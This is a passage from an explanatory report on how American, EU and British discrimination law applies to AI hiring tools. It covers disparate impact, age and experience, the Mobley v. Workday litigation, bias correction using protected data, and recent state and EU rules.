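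The EEOC has been acting on the opinion piece by piece. On 28 October 2026 it rescinded its guidance on arrest and conviction records with immediate effect, but said employers need not abandon lawful practices they had adopted in response to it. According to Law360, the latest report available, the withdrawal of the Uniform Guidelines was still under White House review. The National Law Review describes the agency's timetable as a statement of intent that does not change existing law. Even after a withdrawal, employers would still have to comply with the statute, and Griggs and Albemarle would still be the leading cases on how to do so.

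### Years of experience and age

Under American law, an employer that uses years of experience is not using age. The Supreme Court drew this distinction in Hazen Paper v. Biggins (1993), after the company fired Walter Biggins at 62, a few weeks before his pension rights would have vested at ten years' service. The Court held that years of service and age are "analytically distinct", even though they usually rise together. A 35-year-old may have served ten years and a 60-year-old may have joined last month, so an employer can act on length of service without acting on age.

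The decision concerned intentional discrimination, and an employer still discriminates by age if it uses length of service because it assumes that long-serving people are old. This distinction is difficult to apply to a trained model, which has a weight on years of experience but no assumption about older people that a court could examine. If the developer deleted birth dates from the data, that weight may have absorbed some of their effect.

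Applicants can try to avoid having to prove intent by claiming disparate impact. In Smith v. City of Jackson (2005), the Supreme Court allowed such claims under the federal Age Discrimination in Employment Act, but gave employers an easier defence than in race and sex cases. Employers need only show that they relied on a reasonable factor other than age, and need not adopt a better alternative.

Whether job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under the age discrimination law depends on where they sue. Dale Kleber, a 58-year-old lawyer, applied to CareFusion, a medical-products company, for a post that asked for three to seven years of legal experience and no more. The company hired a 29-year-old. In 2019 the Seventh Circuit, which covers Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, ruled 8–4 that the law's disparate-impact provision protects employees but not outside applicants. The Eleventh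 Circuit had reached the same result in 2016. Congress added applicants to Title VII's parallel provision in 1972 but never made the same change to the age law.

A seven-year cap on experience is much easier to challenge in some states than in others, even though it is clearly related to age. Younger applicants cannot challenge a ten-year minimum as age discrimination under federal law in any state, because the Age Discrimination in Employment Act protects only people aged 40 and over.

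### Mobley v. Workday

A federal court in California has ruled the other way on applicants, in the case testing how these rules apply to hiring software. Derek Mobley, a black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday in February 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used its software and was rejected every time. Some rejections came within hours, and according to HR Dive some arrived in the middle of the night, which led him to infer that no person had read the application. Dayton's BIN 1340's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), which draws on Reuters, adds that his résumé names Morehouse College, which the plaintiffs argue could have indicated his race. Karvonen and Marks found that a link to Morehouse could sway some language models, though nobody has shown that Workday's tools respond to it.

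Workday is not the employer, so the court first had to decide whether the law applied to it. Judge Rita Lin rejected the argument that Workday was an employment agency, because it did not recruit candidates. *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (Akin Gump, 2026) explains that she accepted it could be the employers' "agent", because customers had plausibly delegated to it their traditional job of rejecting and advancing applicants. She dismissed the claim that Workday meant to discriminate, leaving only the disparate impact claim.

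In May 2025 the judge in *Mobley v. Workday* let people aged 40 and over join the age claim as a group, and more than 15,000 have. On 6 March 2026 she ruled that the age discrimination law covers job applicants. Workday had argued that it did not, because Congress had tried and failed to add them. HR Dive reports that she replied that the Supreme Court has rejected similar arguments. In July she refused to let Workday appeal the ruling immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

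Judge Lin's order of 22 June 2026 concerns career gaps. One plaintiff, Jill Hughes, has asthma and has survived cancer. The amended complaint says that hiring algorithms can detect signs of illness, such as medical leave or patterns that suggest treatment and recovery, and screen people out because of them. Judge Lin let the claim go ahead. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), a Reuters report, says the theory is based on "proxy indicators", such as gaps in employment history.

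The order decides a point of procedure, not whether a gap is a proxy for disability. Workday had argued only that the plaintiffs lacked permission to add that theory, and lawyers at Duane Morris point out that it did not dispute that the allegations were sufficient. The plaintiffs still have to show that the software uses gaps in this way.

Workday replied that its technology "looks only at job qualifications, not protected traits like race, age, or disability". Even if this is true, it does not answer the claim, because disparate-impact law covers neutral criteria. A work history is a job qualification, but it can also contain gaps caused by illness. Federal disability law also forbids requirements that screen out or tend to screen out disabled people, unless those requirements are job-related and necessary. Evidence that gaps predict worse work, or that the tool gives them no weight, would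 be a more useful defence.

Workday also said that it rigorously tests its products for harm to protected groups. The plaintiffs asked to see the data, but a magistrate judge refused in May 2026 because Workday's lawyers had curated the data and used the results, which made them privileged, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*. The law on privilege may well require this, but the public has to rely on the company's own account of what the tests found.

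The June order also widened the case geographically. Workday argued that California's discrimination law could not cover people outside the state who were applying for jobs outside it. Judge Lin disagreed, because the complaint says the company designs, runs and controls the tools from its California headquarters. Maatman, Brown and Underwood stress in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that the company would be liable for its own conduct, whether or not its customers are liable for theirs. This could matter a good deal now that federal agencies have turned against disparate impact, because a state law would then apply to the supplier's software across the country.

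Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that in September the plaintiffs asked to bring their claims on race, sex, age and disability as class actions. Workday opposed this on 10 November and asked the judge to break up the age group as well. The plaintiffs challenge three features, which compare a résumé with a job posting, measure how well an application fits a vacancy, and find past applicants for recruiters. Workday says that two companies built the features on different data, that each customer decides whether to switch them on, and that for the overwhelming majority of the 15,000, there is no evidence that the software scored them.

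Its most interesting argument is about cause. The plaintiffs' statements describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled a challenged feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This weakens the inference that an algorithm was responsible for a string of rejections, but it is weak evidence that the features do no harm. The plaintiffs say that employers received 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and made 27 million offers, or one for every 13 applications, so most applications fail with or without the tool. Testing for harm requires comparing groups' pass rates when a feature is on and when it is off. The plaintiffs' expert could not do this for age because the data Workday handed over do not include anyone's age.

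Judge Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether any of the three features has an adverse impact, or whether the qualifications they reward are job-related.

### Using protected data to correct a model

The remedy described earlier for inflated weights requires each past applicant's race or sex during training, then assigns every new applicant the same value for race or sex. American law has no clear rule on whether an employer may do this.

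The 1991 Act forbids employers to adjust test scores, or to use different pass marks, on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. An employer that added two points to every score in group B would break this rule, even if the points cancelled an error in the test. The training correction does not adjust scores by group. In the earlier example, a degree holder in either group scores 10 after the correction.

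Ricci gives some further support. The Court objected to New Haven discarding the results after people had taken the exam, but said an employer may consider beforehand how to design a test so that everyone has a fair opportunity. Training a model resembles this design stage because it happens before anyone is scored.

The Office of Legal Counsel regards even race-neutral steps as intentional discrimination if their purpose is to alter the racial balance. A developer who reruns the training until the impact ratio reaches 0.8 could be accused of this. A developer who removes the extra points that past managers gave to group A has a stronger defense, because the aim is to measure the degree's value correctly and the ratio may stay low afterwards. This correction is probably lawful, but an employer that relies on it should record the reason for it before seeing the results.

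The opinion keeps the rule that an employer may be liable for refusing an equally effective alternative with less impact. Nobody can tell which of two models has less impact without data on race and sex, so an employer that avoids all such data cannot comply with that rule.

Disability is harder to account for because federal law generally bars employers from asking applicants about disabilities before making an offer, so most training data will not record them.

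European data law also restricts the data developers can use to correct bias. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation treats race and health as special categories, which an organisation may process only under listed exceptions. Sex and age are ordinary personal data, so a developer can correct for sex fairly easily but for race only with difficulty. The EU's AI Act lets suppliers of high-risk systems use special categories to detect and correct bias, but only if other data, including synthetic data, would not suffice, and only if the suppliers protect the data and delete them afterwards. British law allows organisations to process such data to monitor equal treatment but not to make decisions about individuals, so it fits a correction made in training better than one made when scoring an applicant.

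Guessing applicants' sex or ethnicity when that data is missing is risky too. In 2024 Britain's data regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, audited suppliers of recruitment software and found that some inferred these characteristics from details such as applicants' names. It objected that the guesses were too inaccurate for monitoring bias properly, and that suppliers often made them without telling the applicants.

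### Objective justification in Europe

European law treats similar cases as indirect discrimination. If a neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, the employer must justify it. In Bilka-Kaufhaus (1986), the EU's Court of Justice required such a rule to meet a real business need and to be suitable and necessary for meeting it. Under Britain's Equality Act, the rule must be a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. Neither system uses a fixed threshold like the four-fifths rule.

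The necessity requirement is much of what makes this test strict. Greece required police academy entrants to be at least 1.70 metres tall, which excluded far more women than men. In Kalliri (2017), the Court of Justice accepted that police work can require physical fitness, but doubted that height measured it and said that the state could test candidates' physical ability instead. The same reasoning extends easily to requiring a degree as a proxy for a skill.

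Courts are more lenient about length of service. Bernadette Cadman, an inspector at Britain's Health and Safety Executive, earned up to £9,000 a year less than men in the same grade, largely because the men had served longer. In Cadman (2006), the Court of Justice held that rewarding length of service is generally appropriate, since experience usually helps people do their work better. An employer need not prove this for each job unless a worker presents evidence that raises "serious doubts" about whether experience matters in that job. The employer must then justify its pay rule in detail.

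Cadman concerned pay for people already in the job, whereas a hiring tool counts years spent elsewhere, which predict performance much less well than years in the job. An applicant could use the validation studies to raise serious doubts about a ten-year minimum. An employer would reply that the studies report averages and that its own job is different, but it would then have to produce evidence about that job.

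European age discrimination law also protects young people, so a minimum experience requirement needs a justification there that it does not need under American age discrimination law. The EU's employment directive lists such requirements among the rules that member states may allow if they are proportionate.

A 2012 decision of the UK Supreme Court bears directly on résumé tools. Terence Homer, a legal adviser to the police, was in his early sixties when his employer made a law degree a condition of the top pay grade. He could not have finished one part-time before he retired at 65. The Court held that the rule put people of his age at a disadvantage, and sent the case back for a tribunal to decide whether the rule was justified. Lady Hale warned that a requirement can suit its aim and still go further than necessary to achieve it.

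In Essop v. Home Office (2017), civil servants challenged a general skills test that they had to pass for promotion. Minority candidates passed at about 40% of the rate of white candidates, and nobody could explain why. The Court held that the claimants had to show that the test caused the disadvantage, but did not have to explain why it did. The employer then had to justify the test. This helps applicants assessed by a model that even its developers cannot fully interpret. It also differs from the Justice Department's approach, under which outside causes of a disparity count in the employer's favour.

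### The EU AI Act and American state rules

The EU's AI Act classifies software that filters applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk. Suppliers will have to manage risks, examine their training data for bias, keep records and design the system so that people can oversee it. Employers will have to assign competent staff to oversee it, monitor how it performs and tell applicants that they are using it. An amendment postponed the start of these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review reported in July 2026 in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

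The Act does not say which qualifications are job-related. Equality law, which already applies, decides whether a degree filter is justified, so a supplier could document the filter thoroughly and still lose a discrimination case over it.

Some American states have gone further than the federal government. California's rules on automated decisions in employment, which took effect on 1 October 2025, define a proxy as a characteristic "closely correlated" with a protected one. This could cover career gaps and perhaps some degrees. An employer can still defend a practice with an adverse impact as a business necessity, and courts may consider whether the employer tested the tool for bias and what it did about the results. Employers must also keep the tool's data for four years.

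Since 1 January 2026, Illinois has banned employers from using AI in hiring if it has the effect of discriminating against a protected class, and from using zip codes as a proxy for a protected class. An employer there would be unwise to score applicants by distance from work, even if distance is a good predictor of who will stay. The law also requires employers to tell people when they use AI for such decisions.

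Connecticut's Senate Bill 5, in force since 1 October 2026, bars employers from citing their use of AI as a defence to a discrimination claim. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, calls it the strictest provision on employers' liability in any state. That may overstate its effect, since blaming the software was never a strong defence to a disparate impact claim.

New York City has required annual bias audits of automated hiring tools since 2023. Employers must publish impact ratios by sex and race, but the law sets no minimum ratio and does not require employers to show that the tool predicts job performance. The penalty can reach $1,500 per violation per day, according to Mills, yet the state comptroller found in December 2025 that the city was enforcing the law poorly.

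Colorado's law has been the least settled. A broad statute passed in 2024 would have required developers and employers to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination in hiring and other decisions. In 2025, after failing to agree on amendments, the legislature delayed the statute's start from February to 30 June 2026. Lawmakers and industry have continued to argue over its terms, so an employer hiring there should check the current text rather than rely on summaries of the original.
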